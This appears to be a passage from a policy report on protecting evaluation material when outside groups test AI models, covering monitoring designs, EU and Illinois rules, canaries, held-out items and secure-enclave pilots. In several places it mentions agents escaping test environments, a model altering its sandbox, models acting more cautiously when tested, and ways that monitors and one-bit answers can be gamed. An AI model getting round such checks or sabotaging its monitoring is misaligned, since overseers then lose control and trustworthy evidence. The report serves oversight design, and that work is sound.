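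The ECB's rules for hiring an outsider to lead a bank's control team address some of these problems. The bank should vet the person, have them sign a non-disclosure agreement, and make sure they keep no sensitive data after the test. The person cannot work for the testers at the same time. An AI company and an evaluator could adopt the same terms and require that both approve the person.

A limited role for the intermediary is probably easier to arrange. If it reads only the flagged transcripts, it sees about 44 per run in the earlier example, and the owner sees none of the false alarms. But the owner has to accept the intermediary's judgement that they were false.

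### Combining the designs

No single design covers every kind of breach, but some combine well because they rely on different records. For the cyber evaluation, a reasonable combination would be:

- The owner monitors its own account records for unfamiliar addresses and unusual volumes.
- The evaluator monitors network traffic and transcripts, and its software can stop a run.
- The owner receives a checkpoint of the sealed log every minute.
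- An independent reviewer reads disputed flags and opens the log for cause.

If an agent reached the internet, the evaluator's software would cut it off within seconds and send the owner the time and address. If a thief used a stolen key from another location, the owner would notice without seeing any prompts. If the evaluator tried to conceal a breach, the owner would depend on a discrepancy between the records or a complaint from outside to discover it. The main weakness of this combination is that either might come too late to prevent harm.

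Whether the owner should accept this weakness depends on the test. Brundage and colleagues propose several levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. At higher levels, auditors assume less and try to rule out deception as well as error, but the work costs more. The same approach would suit monitoring evaluators. If the test is a set of questions put to an ordinary version of the model, the owner could reasonably trust the evaluator to monitor itself. But a "helpful-only" model will assist with an attack, and Charnock and colleagues warn that in an extreme case a malicious evaluator could use one for a real cyberattack. When providing such a model, the owner could reasonably insist that somebody outside the evaluator's organisation read the transcripts during the test.

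### The case for letting the owner see more

Some of the arguments for owner visibility are strong, and they apply even if the evaluator is trustworthy.

#### Quicker intervention

The owner can suspend a key within seconds, without waiting for a report from the evaluator. It also knows how its model tends to misbehave. If it saw transcripts from several evaluators, it might recognise a problem that looked like an isolated oddity to each of them.

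However, visibility helps catch problems sooner only if someone is watching and understands the test. Anthropic had some of the Irregular transcripts for months before anyone noticed the problem. If an agent leaves the test environment, the evaluator can usually act sooner than the owner because it controls the machines. The case for letting the owner see the test is stronger for misconduct by the evaluator's staff, since the evaluator may be slow to report its own people. An intermediary could provide the same protection without showing the test to the owner, but only if both sides can find one they trust.

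#### Help with drawing out the model's abilities

If an evaluator uses a model badly, it may conclude that a dangerous model is safe. Anthropic was referring to this risk when it said it could have done more to help the early audit by ARC, now METR. Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) explains that getting a model to perform near its limits is a difficult research problem, and that most of the expertise is inside AI companies.

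Anthropic gave another example from HELM, a Stanford project that runs standard tests on many companies' models. At the time, prompts for Claude needed a particular format, and without it the model could respond uncharacteristically. HELM didn't use that format, so its results gave a misleading impression of Claude. HELM's developers used the same prompts for every model to keep the comparison consistent. Secrecy didn't cause the problem, and showing Anthropic the questions wouldn't have changed the developers' approach.

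Sharing more about the model, the alternative that Bucknall and colleagues prefer, would have worked here. The model's owner could supply the right prompt format, recommended settings and a list of known weaknesses before the test. But this wouldn't cover problems that appear only during a run.

For those, TIBER-EU offers a useful example. If the testers get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as information or access to an internal system, and someone records the help given. A separate owner team could help an AI evaluator in the same way. The evaluator might report that the agent stops using its tools after about 500 steps, and the team might suggest a different setting. Neither the evaluator nor the team would have to tell the developers what the tools were for. This help takes staff time, though. Anthropic found that supporting ARC's audit full-time diverted resources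 from its own evaluations.

#### Scrutiny of the evaluator's work

Evaluators make mistakes that a score alone may not reveal. Anthropic once ran a test of social bias in which some of its models scored zero because they weren't answering the questions, though the score seemed to mean that they were unbiased. Anthropic found the mistake after one of the test's main developers, who worked there, asked whether the models were answering at all. This happened inside one company, but an outside evaluator could make the same mistake, and an owner that could read the transcripts might notice it.

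Bucknall and colleagues find the argument for scrutiny compelling and note that it applies to the public as well as the owner. They suggest that an accreditation body could assess evaluators and approve those that meet a quality standard. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) propose in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* that national authorities do this.

The EU rules for bank tests, for example, normally require an external testing team to have a manager with at least five years' experience and at least two other testers with two years each. The provider must also supply five references from earlier work and carry insurance that covers misconduct and negligence.

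But accreditation assesses only the organisation, and a well-qualified team can still misread a result. For an individual test, a reviewer from another accredited evaluator could check a sample of transcripts and the scoring. The evaluator running the test could also commit to its plan in advance. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) proposes that the organisers of a sealed exam for AI models publish a hash of the encrypted tasks, so that others can later check that nobody changed them. If an evaluator did the same with its questions, answer key and scoring rules, the owner could be confident that the evaluator hadn't adjusted the test after seeing early results, though the owner still wouldn't know whether the questions were good.

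#### Matching visibility to the material

Bucknall and colleagues also suggest that an evaluation's transparency should depend on how much privacy it needs. Tests that depend on national-security information would stay private, while tests in less sensitive areas could be more open. The owners of some government tests may have to keep them private because, as Anthropic notes, experts with security clearances may be limited in what they can tell AI developers outside classified settings.

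An evaluator could apply the same principle within a single test. It might write 100 practice tasks in addition to its 2,000 confidential ones and let the owner watch the model attempt only the practice tasks. The owner's staff could point out a bad prompt format, a broken tool or a scoring error. The evaluator would then fix the problems and run the confidential tasks without the owner watching.

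The practice tasks need to resemble the confidential ones closely enough to reveal the same problems. But the closer the resemblance, the more the owner learns about the method, and a model trained on the practice tasks might do better on the confidential ones. The evaluator can reduce this risk by holding the practice session shortly before the test and recording the model's version number, so that the owner has little opportunity to retrain the model first. It should also write new practice tasks for the next model.

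## Holding the model owner to promises about test material

An ordinary API lets the model owner read the evaluator's questions, so the evaluator has to rely on the owner's promise about how it will use them. Brundage and colleagues recommend that companies commit "not to view, retain, or train on evaluation inputs and outputs" unless the auditor explicitly consents.

### Which acts the promise forbids

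The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) contains a similar promise. In its Appendix 3.5, companies that sign the Code agree not to undermine outside evaluations by "storing and/or analysing inputs and/or outputs from test runs" without the evaluators' "express permission".

The two wordings overlap but do not cover exactly the same acts. The table gives one plausible reading of each.

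| What the owner does without permission | Brundage and colleagues' wording | EU Code's wording |
|---|---|---|
| An employee reads a prompt | Forbidden (viewing) | Probably forbidden (analysing) |
| A server keeps the prompt after sending the reply | Forbidden (retaining) | Forbidden (storing) |
| The owner trains a model on the prompts | Forbidden (training) | Forbidden in effect, since training normally requires storage |
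| Software scans the prompt for dangerous content, then deletes it | Unclear | Probably forbidden (analysing) |
| The owner keeps a count of requests and their sizes | Probably allowed | Unclear |

The last two rows matter most for real-time monitoring. If the Code forbids automated scanning without permission, an evaluator can veto any monitoring by the owner that involves reading the test. But an owner could argue that the Code forbids only storage and analysis that undermine the evaluation, and that a scan for bioweapons requests does not undermine it. Both sides could appeal to the provision that signatories should interpret the Code in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risks.

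A contract can settle the question by listing what the evaluator permits. For the cyber evaluation, the list might read:

- The owner's software may scan each prompt for biological-weapons content while serving the request.
- The owner may keep the resulting flag, the time and the request number for 30 days, but not the text.
- The owner may keep request counts and network addresses for security and billing.
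- No employee may read a prompt or reply unless the independent reviewer approves.
- The same limits apply to backups, to the owner's cloud provider, and to anything the owner derives from the text, such as a summary.

Without the last item, an owner could delete a transcript but keep a model-written summary that describes the task.

These promises also don't cover what evaluators hand over themselves. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that compares AI companies' safety practices, notes that outside testers gave Anthropic summaries of their initial findings so that the company could reproduce those findings. An evaluator that does this should agree with the company on who may see the summary and what they may do with it.

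### Whom the EU Code binds

The Code binds only companies that choose to sign it, and this chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign.

Signatories to the Code normally have to arrange an outside evaluation. They can skip it if the model is similar to, or safer than, one already judged safe, or if they can't find a qualified evaluator despite an early search. The Code's example of such a search is a public call lasting 20 business days.

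Evaluators must also have expertise in the risk, suitable information security, and an agreement to protect any commercially confidential information they receive. The European Commission says its AI Office, which supervises these models, is working with experts on more detailed requirements for evaluators' qualifications and independence.

Other parts of the Code give owners reasons to look at test traffic or keep it. Samwald and colleagues want companies to provide engineering support, including help checking results for software bugs and refusals that artificially lower a score. They also warn that information about a serious incident may be lost or overwritten before the company notices the incident, so companies should already have processes for tracking that information. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories must keep detailed records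 of their safety work for at least ten years.

An owner can probably meet these requirements without storing every prompt. It could keep the evaluator's final report and ask permission before an engineer opens a transcript to look for a bug. But if an evaluator refused all access, the owner might reasonably say it couldn't provide the support the Code expects.

### What regulators can enforce

#### The European Commission

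Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the EU's AI Act. But the ban on storing test inputs is in the Code, not the Act. Companies can use the Code to demonstrate compliance with the Act, although under its terms, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

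An owner that secretly kept an evaluator's prompts would therefore not automatically owe a fine. The Act does require the owner to evaluate its model properly, though, and the Commission could treat the breach as a sign that the owner had not. A fine would still not compensate the evaluator, so the evaluator needs a contract, which could require the owner to report any breach promptly and pay for replacement test items.

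The European Commission can also test models itself. According to its *Article 92* page, the AI Office may evaluate a model to check compliance or investigate systemic risks. It can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means. An owner that refuses access can be fined, so these tests do not depend on the owner's goodwill the way most external evaluations do.

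Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755, which sets detailed rules for these tests, entered into force on 10 August 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, the rules cover, among other things, the means of access, the selection of experts and the protection of confidential information. They also cover a company's access to the file and its written observations on preliminary findings. Access to the file could create a new risk to test material, because a company facing a fine has a strong reason to ask for the questions behind a finding. Experts who want to reuse their questions should agree with the Commission beforehand on what it would disclose.

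#### Illinois

On 6 July 2026, the governor of Illinois signed a law requiring outside audits of large AI developers, which the California and New York laws do not require. The law takes effect in January 2027, but the audit requirement starts a year later (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). It applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

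An audit under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* examines whether the developer has complied with the law's safety requirements, and need not include any test of a model. The audit's confidentiality rules mainly protect the developer, which may stop auditors from taking notes or copying documents and may require them to work on its premises. The audit provisions don't limit what the developer does with the auditor's own material. The auditor's report must describe the methods used, and the developer receives the unredacted version. The Act exempts working papers that reach state officials from public records requests, but this doesn't keep them from the developer.

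The Act could still help an evaluator indirectly. Developers must publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. They must follow the framework and not make materially false statements about doing so. If an owner wrote its no-retention promise into the framework, the annual auditor would have a reason to check it, and the Attorney General could probably act on a breach. The Act doesn't require owners to include that promise, so evaluators would have to ask for it.

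#### A shared standard for contracts

Most evaluators will depend on their contracts, which they usually negotiate one at a time and keep secret. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, recommends baseline standards for these contracts. Brundage and colleagues describe its AEF-1 standard as the first for frontier AI evaluation. Under AEF-1, payment must not depend on the results, evaluators must disclose conflicts of interest, and they should be free to choose their methods.

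That freedom helps protect confidentiality, because an evaluator that needed the owner's approval for its metrics would have to reveal them. But the conditions Brundage and colleagues describe mostly concern independence, so an evaluator that uses the standard should make sure its contract also covers whether the owner may view, store, analyze or train on test material.

### How zero data retention works

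The most common way to carry out a no-storage promise is zero data retention, in which the server holds a request only in memory and does not copy it to the usual abuse-monitoring log. The owner still keeps billing records, which typically show the account, the time and the number of tokens.

The arrangement works only for requests that the server can answer without keeping the data afterward. Uploaded files, batch jobs and saved conversations have to be stored, so the promise usually doesn't cover them. Some services also speed up repeated prompts with a cache, which may hold a processed form of the text for minutes or hours. An evaluator can avoid most of these problems by turning off optional storage and sending the full history with each request, as many agent harnesses already do.

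Exceptions for abuse monitoring can matter more. OpenAI's exception for images that may show child sexual abuse is narrow and would rarely affect an evaluation. But under a general exception for flagged content, an owner with a filter as strict as Fable 5's could keep almost all of a biology or hacking test, despite promising zero data retention.

OpenAI offers evaluators zero data retention "where needed", but Anthropic ruled it out for Fable 5 and then allowed it for Opus 5. Because terms can change from one model to the next, an evaluator should get them in writing for the exact version it will test. An owner may also agree to different terms for contracted evaluators than it offers to customers.

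### What the owner can no longer detect

A model owner that deletes every prompt can still block a request that is dangerous by itself, but it will have more trouble noticing a breach that is visible only across many requests, such as an attempt to copy the model.

Suppose the owner's software gives each request a suspicion score. Scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and average 0 for harmless requests and 0.3 for requests from a breach. If the software flags scores above 3.09, it will flag one harmless request in 1,000 and about one breach request in 380. A single flag is weak evidence of a breach, because over 400 requests a harmless account would trigger at least one flag about 33% of the time, and a breaching account about 65% of the time.

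Averaging the scores works much better. If the 400 scores are independent, their average has a standard error of 1/√400, or 0.05, so the breaching account's expected average is six standard errors above zero. An alarm set at about 0.155 would wrongly flag one harmless account in 1,000 but catch the breach more than 99% of the time. Real requests from the same task tend to resemble one another, which would reduce the advantage of averaging.

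The owner could calculate this average by deleting each prompt and keeping only a running total of the scores, if the evaluator permits that much analysis. But when the alarm went off, the owner would have no prompts to check. It also couldn't rescore old requests after learning about a new kind of abuse, or recognise a hacking tool that someone had built from 20 harmless-looking pieces. Hacking tests would raise the total even when the evaluator stayed within bounds, so the owner would need a separate threshold for them.

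The evaluator could keep the missing record instead, storing the full text in a sealed log that an independent reviewer would open if the running total looked suspicious. Or the owner could keep an encrypted copy that it can't decrypt alone.

How much the owner loses under zero data retention depends on the test. The owner would learn little from a long record of 300 fixed questions put to an ordinary version of the model. But if an evaluator sends 130,000 requests to a model without its usual safeguards, the owner would have good reason to refuse zero data retention unless someone else kept a record.

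### Checking whether the owner kept its promise

An evaluator can look for signs that its questions reached a later model's training data, or have someone inspect the owner's systems.

#### Canaries

A canary is a distinctive piece of text, typically a long string of random characters, that the evaluator puts in its test material and nowhere else. A model has practically no chance of guessing such a string, so if a later model can reproduce it, the material was probably in the training data. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors consider adding canaries for this purpose.

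A more sensitive version uses the probabilities that a model assigns to text:

1. The evaluator generates 1,000 random strings of the same form, picks one at random for the test, and keeps the other 999 secret.
2. When the owner's next model appears, the evaluator obtains the probability that it assigns to each string.
3. If the model never trained on the canary, the canary has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking first.

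This needs grey-box access, and the evaluator should use new strings next time because the check itself sends all 1,000 to the owner.

A positive result is strong evidence that the model was trained on the test material, as long as the canary string didn't leak some other way. Giving each owner a different canary helps to trace the source of a leak. A negative result is much weaker evidence that the model wasn't trained on the material, because a model may not memorise a string that it saw once, and an owner can remove unusual strings before training or have staff rewrite the questions. Canaries also can't detect an employee who only read the test.

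A random string in a prompt might also signal to the model that it is being tested, which could change its behaviour. The evaluator could use an invented detail instead, such as the name of a fictional laboratory supplier. This is less conspicuous and might survive light rewriting, but the evaluator has to make sure the name doesn't appear elsewhere.

#### Held-back items

The evaluator can also test whether exposure has improved the model's score. Before the first test, it randomly divides its items into two halves, then sends one half to the owner's model and holds back the other. When the owner's next model arrives, the evaluator runs both halves on it. Because the split was random, the halves should differ in difficulty only by chance, so a clearly higher score on the exposed half suggests that some of those items leaked.

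Small leaks are hard to detect this way. At about 50% accuracy, each half needs roughly 3.92/d² items for an 80% chance of finding a gap of d at the usual 5% significance level. That is 98 items for a gap of 20 percentage points, 392 for 10 points and 1,568 for 5 points. Few agent tests have that many tasks. The evaluator can also run both halves on other companies' models that have never received the exposed items. If those models score higher on the exposed half too, that half may be easier.

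The items could have leaked from the evaluator's own computers, so a real gap doesn't identify who leaked them. The owner could also break its promise without creating a gap. Its staff could read the exposed items and write training questions about the same skills, which might raise the scores on both halves equally.

Held-back items also run out, since sending them through the owner's API exposes them. In July, NIST (2026) launched a programme that avoids this by keeping the data in its own environment, where developers can volunteer their models for testing on data they haven't seen. However, the owner of an unreleased frontier model may be reluctant to put it in someone else's environment.

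#### Audits of the logging systems

Canaries and score comparisons can't detect an owner that stores test material without training on it. An outside auditor could check for this directly, without seeing any real test questions. The evaluator would send a few harmless requests containing marker strings through its zero-retention account. Later, the auditor would choose which logs, backups and training datasets to search, and reveal the strings only when the search began.

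If a marker turned up after the deletion deadline, the owner would have broken its promise, at least for that request. A search that found no markers would be weaker or stronger evidence depending on how thorough it was. If one stored record in 1,000 contained test text that the auditor could recognise, a random sample of 3,000 records would include at least one such record about 95% of the time, since 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95. But the auditor would never find a copy in a system that the owner had left off the list.

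This limit applies to company audits more generally. The second of Brundage and colleagues' four assurance levels involves months of work and might cost $1 million or more. An audit at this level can find gaps between policy and practice in the areas it examines, but not sophisticated fraud or problems in systems it doesn't sample. The highest level would include tamper-evident logging across the company's infrastructure. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that this might be achievable in late 2027 if significant investment began soon.

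Until then, an employee may be the most likely source of evidence that an owner has deliberately kept or used a test. Brundage and colleagues recommend protected channels and rewards for whistleblowers, and say auditors should draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without good reason. Levi and colleagues note that Illinois will prohibit retaliation against some whistleblowers. The Act's definition covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who found an evaluator's questions in a training dataset might not qualify.

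## Checking an evaluation inside a sealed computing environment

A model owner's promise not to keep test questions is hard to check because the owner's servers handle the questions in readable form. The owner and the evaluator can avoid this problem by running the test in an enclave, an isolated part of a computer that even the computer's operator cannot read. If the model receives the questions only inside the enclave, the owner has no readable text to store or train on, and the evaluator never receives the model's weights.

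### How an enclave shows what it is running

Suppose the testing group wants to send its 300 virology questions to an enclave on a cloud company's computer. It needs to know that the enclave is genuine and that the program inside won't pass the questions on. Attestation, a hardware-signed statement of exactly which program an enclave is running, helps with both. Trask and colleagues describe roughly this process:

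1. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a private signing key from them, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
2. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory. Someone who read the memory from outside would find only encrypted data.
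3. As the software loads, each layer computes a hash of the next one before starting it. These hashes, called measurements, cover everything from the operating system to the evaluation program.
4. The evaluator sends the enclave a random number and asks for a report. The chip signs a report containing the measurements, the random number and a public key that the enclave has just created. The random number stops anyone from passing off an old report as a new one.
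5. The evaluator checks the signature and compares the measurements with the ones it expects. If they match, it uses the enclave's public key to open an encrypted connection and sends the questions.

Large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which need their own check. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) describes a system in which the user's computer verifies both the main processor and an Nvidia H100 GPU before it sends any data.

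A measurement is a string of characters, so the evaluator has to know which program it belongs to. The usual solution is a reproducible build, in which anyone who builds the program from its published source code gets an identical file and therefore the same measurement. The evaluator can build the program itself or ask someone it trusts to do so. The chip's firmware is closed-source, so everyone has to trust the manufacturer for that part.

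Attestation identifies the program but doesn't show that it is safe. The attestation report would be just as valid if the program copied every question to the owner, so someone has to read the program before the test.

### Approving the program instead of watching the run

For the virology test, the program could load the model, ask it each question once, encrypt the answers for the evaluator, erase everything and stop. The owner can see from the code that the evaluator will get at most 300 answers and no weights, and the evaluator can see that the program won't send the questions to the owner. Once both have approved the code, they can use attestation to confirm that the enclave is running it.

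The owner then has much less reason to watch the run. The program itself enforces some limits that a monitor would otherwise check, such as the number of requests. But the owner still doesn't know what the questions are about. To be sure that they concern only virology, it has to trust the evaluator or add a monitor to the program.

The owner should also limit the size of the output, because the evaluator's code could hide pieces of the weights in it. For example, 300 answers of 3 kilobytes each take up about 0.9 megabytes, while the weights of a trillion-parameter model, stored at one byte per parameter, take up about a terabyte. Even if the output consisted entirely of stolen weights, the evaluator would get less than a millionth of the model.

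Reading each other's code creates a new confidentiality problem, because the code that runs the model can reveal its architecture and the evaluator's code can reveal how the evaluator scores answers. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out the sensitive parts. Software then verifies that the hidden code uses only functions from an agreed list, such as adding or multiplying numbers, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

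Checking an evaluation inside a sealed computing environment protects the questions, but it doesn't show that the model is behaving normally. Hidden code built entirely from harmless arithmetic could still make the model answer more cautiously during a test.

### The 2024 pilot with public material

OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK institute tried out the method in 2024 using public material, so no secrets were at risk. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old model, in place of its own, and the institute supplied five rows of CAMEL-bio, a set of biology questions and answers. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues write in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that they mainly wanted to learn how two organisations could jointly approve a computation on material that each kept private.

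Each organisation set up a server holding its real material and a mock version with the same format but invented contents. A researcher wrote the evaluation code using the mock versions and submitted it, along with rules for how the enclave could use the material and who would get the results. Staff on both sides reviewed and signed the code. The enclave, which ran on Microsoft's cloud, then received the model and the questions over encrypted connections, ran the code, sent the results to the researcher and shut down.

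Writing, approving and running the evaluation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Moving the material, running the code and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, or about 4%. Most of the time went to reaching agreement, which would presumably take far longer in a real evaluation with lawyers and security staff.

Confidentiality in the pilot was incomplete on both sides. The researcher could see the model's architecture but not its weights. Anthropic could read the evaluation code but not the dataset, according to Beers and Toner (2025) in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*. An evaluator whose code contained a secret scoring method would have revealed it to Anthropic. The pilot also didn't test whether a company would trust an enclave with a valuable model, because it used GPT-2, which was already public.

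### The 2026 pilot with a proprietary model

Google DeepMind took that step with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of its smaller proprietary models. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced the result on 27 August. "Double-blind" here means the evaluator cannot see the model's weights and the model's owner cannot see the test.

Two evaluators took part, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, went first, using unreleased prompts that the benchmark maker MLCommons had kept in reserve. No model had ever processed these prompts, which covered subjects such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute followed with its own prompts, meant to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore.

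The parties used PySyft, OpenMined's open-source software for approving and running code on data that the code's author cannot see. Trask and colleagues set out the general workflow in seven steps:

1. The owner prepares the weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator prepares its questions and evaluation code.
2. One of them rents and starts the enclave. This gives it one extra power, which is to switch the enclave off.
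3. Both ask the enclave for its attestation report and check it.
4. If the two sides' code has to fit together closely, they can exchange mock versions of the model and the test.
5. Each side uploads its code and confidential material.
6. Each side reviews the other's code, apart from any blacked-out parts, and approves it.
7. The enclave runs the code and releases the result to one or both of them, as agreed.

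An owner that hosts the enclave can therefore stop a test without seeing any of it. The owner could also misuse this power, so the agreement still needs rules about pauses.

The evaluators could not see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the responses. AVERI decrypted the responses to its prompts, and its staff graded them. Because full responses left the enclave, not just a score, any ban on using them to train another model would still depend on a contract.

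#### How far AVERI had to trust Google

The announcement states flatly that Google cannot see the evaluator's prompts. The technical report by Trask and colleagues is more cautious, and describes three ways in which the arrangement fell short of the design:

- Gemini depends on proprietary code that Google couldn't replace with open-source parts in the time available. Nobody outside Google could inspect all of it, and the agreed list of functions couldn't cover all of it either. AVERI knew this and accepted it.
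- Google's own service signed and verified the attestation report.
- Outsiders can read the source code of the enclave's operating system, but they cannot rebuild an identical copy, because each build includes private signing keys.

The pilot is still an important advance on 2024, because both sides put real secrets at risk. But AVERI had to trust Google more than the term "double-blind" suggests. People from the organisations that took part also wrote the report, so it isn't an independent assessment. It doesn't give the number of prompts or the scores, so it's hard to judge how well the method would work for a large test.

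### Computing costs and staff time

Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead at less than 5%, but they took this figure from a 2023 Nvidia article rather than measuring it during the pilot. They consider legal agreements and code review a bigger obstacle than computing.

An enclave can slow a test much more if the evaluator wants to look inside the model. Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, recorded the internal activity of GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, in an enclave with eight GPUs. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, report that the enclave slowed this work by 33% to 38%, compared with 5% to 7% for ordinary use of a model. McCann-Sayles and Verma's company, Tinfoil, supplied the enclave.

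The main processor normally sends the GPU a long batch of instructions at once. The recording tool has to interrupt the model after each layer, so the processor has to send instructions one at a time. Encrypting each message between the processor and the GPU adds a small delay, and these delays add up because there are many more messages. McCann-Sayles and Verma think a better-designed tool could avoid part of the slowdown.

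Enclaves without a GPU are a poor choice for large models. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a prototype in which running benchmarks in Amazon's enclaves cost 2.2 times as much as on an ordinary processor and 21.7 times as much as on a GPU.

Model size is another limit. The August pilot used a single GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, would need at least 13 such GPUs for its weights alone. Trask and colleagues plan to extend the method to clusters of GPUs. According to the write-up of the 2024 pilot, the timing of messages between those GPUs could leak information about the model.

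Services for ordinary customers may provide some of the necessary infrastructure. Microsoft already runs language models in enclaves and publishes which versions of the model and system prompt it has approved, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026). Anthropic is researching ways to process customers' data so that it is readable only in servers that can be verified as trustworthy. An owner that had already adapted its model for such a service would have less work for each evaluation.

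### Why fixed questions are easier than agents

A fixed list of questions suits an enclave because the two sides can agree in advance how many requests the program will make, what it will release and when it will stop. The program needs no internet connection, and nobody has to make decisions while it runs.

In open-ended red-teaming, a person reads each answer before deciding what to ask next. An enclave can keep this conversation private by accepting encrypted prompts from the tester's computer. But the program that both sides approve then does little more than pass messages between the tester and the model. The owner can learn almost nothing from it about what the tester will ask, so approving it provides much less assurance than approving a fixed list of prompts.

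Evaluating agents this way is even harder. In the cyber evaluation, the model sends commands to 40 simulated machines and reads the results. If those machines are outside the enclave, the approved program has to let data out at every step. If they are inside, both sides have many more programs to review and measure. They would also have to review any software the agent writes or downloads during the test, which nobody can read in advance.

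Giving the agent internet access removes most of the enclave's remaining benefit, because the owner and the evaluator can no longer rely on a rule that nothing leaves the enclave. Attestation might show that the approved harness was running even while the agent used it to attack a stranger's server. An enclave would not have prevented the incidents at the UK institute.

Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves might help with highly capable models, because if a model altered its own harness or sandbox, the enclave's hash would no longer match and the run would stop. But they describe measuring the software as it loads, so the enclave would have to keep measuring it during the run to catch a later change.

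### Putting a monitor in the enclave

The owner will probably want to monitor any evaluation more open-ended than a fixed list. An open-source prototype from July 2026, called an auditor in a box, shows how an enclave could do this without exposing the text. An openly available language model reads private data inside the enclave, which releases only the kind of answer both sides have agreed on.

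The prototype's developers want, among other things, to let an AI company check its customers' traffic for misuse without being able to read it at will. Their design works as follows:

1. The company and the customer sign a plan. It specifies the data that goes in, every piece of code and every prompt for the language model, and what may come out.
2. The enclave creates a pair of encryption keys. It publishes one with its attestation report and keeps the other, which only the same program on the same chip can recover.
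3. The company encrypts each conversation with the published key and stores only the encrypted copy.
4. To check something, the company sends the encrypted logs and a query to the enclave. The enclave compares the query with the signed plan and rejects it if it is out of scope.
5. If the query is in scope, the enclave runs it on the decrypted logs, filters the answer and releases it. The plan can restrict the answer to a single bit, meaning a yes or a no.

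The scope check exists because software that searches conversations for bioweapons could search them for political opinions with only a change to its prompt. The customer would normally never see that prompt.

Unlike zero data retention, this arrangement lets the company look for patterns across many requests. The developers acknowledge that the arrangement retains data, although in a form that only the enclave can decrypt.

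A customer that disagrees with a flag can appeal by correcting an error in the data or proposing another question whose answer would clear the customer. For example, it might show that a name the monitor took for a politician's is a product name. The enclave evaluates the appeal and records the outcome in a public log, so if a customer keeps trying small changes until one gets past the monitor, the log will show its rejected attempts.

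The developers' argument that the monitor can be very sensitive seems too optimistic for a live evaluation. They reason that a wrongly flagged party should always have evidence to clear itself, but the evaluator may not have recorded the detail it needs. A false alarm can also hold up a run even if the appeal succeeds.

The prototype runs example plans in a real enclave, but it isn't ready for confidential material. Anyone can sign in as either party to the demonstration, and no motivated attacker has seriously tried to break it.

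#### Using it on an evaluator's transcripts

The developers do not apply their design to a model owner monitoring an outside evaluator. Extending it to the cyber evaluation would solve one of the harder problems there, which is that the monitor needs to know the confidential details of the simulated network.

The evaluator would send the names and addresses of its 40 machines to the enclave, where the monitor could use them to distinguish permitted attacks from forbidden ones. The owner would never see the list and might worry that it included a real company's server. A short program in the enclave could check whether all 40 addresses fell within the ranges reserved for private networks, which never lead to a public server, and tell the owner only the result.

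The design would need several changes:

- The prototype examines stored logs when someone sends a query. To stop an agent in time, the monitor would have to read each step as it happened and be able to suspend the API key or disconnect the test machines.
- The company in the prototype's design encrypts a conversation after its server has already handled the readable text. An evaluator would still have to trust the owner not to keep another copy, unless the model under test also ran in an enclave.
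- The public log includes a description, a few words long, of each successful appeal. Even "corrected the name of the hospital server" could reveal part of a test. A numbered list of reasons would be safer.
- The evaluator's network records would have to go to the enclave too. As with a sealed log, the enclave would need somebody else's records to tell if any were missing.

#### How yes-or-no answers can reveal a test

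Restricting each answer to one bit doesn't protect the test if the owner can choose the questions. The owner could ask, "Is the first letter of task 1 between A and M?" Five such questions are enough to identify any letter, because 2⁵ = 32 and the alphabet has only 26 letters. The owner could therefore find a 12-letter name in 60 questions. With a list of 1,000 possible viruses, the owner would need only ten questions to identify the one in a particular task, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

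A single answer can reveal what an evaluator is secretly testing. If the test is whether a model sabotages its own monitoring, the owner would learn this by asking, "Does any task involve a monitor?"

The owner learns far less about the test if the enclave answers one fixed question than if the owner can keep choosing new ones. Suppose the enclave answers "Has any run broken a rule?" once a minute for ten days. If the evaluator stays within bounds, the owner learns only that no run has broken a rule from all 14,400 answers. If the owner could choose a new question every minute, it could use the same number of answers to extract 2,880 letters of the test, or roughly 500 words.

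The difference is in how predictable the answers are. If the owner already believes there is a 99% chance that the answer will be "no breach", the answer gives it on average

−0.99 log₂ 0.99 − 0.01 log₂ 0.01 ≈ 0.08 bits

of information. A question that divides the possibilities in half, like the one about the first letter, gives it a full bit.

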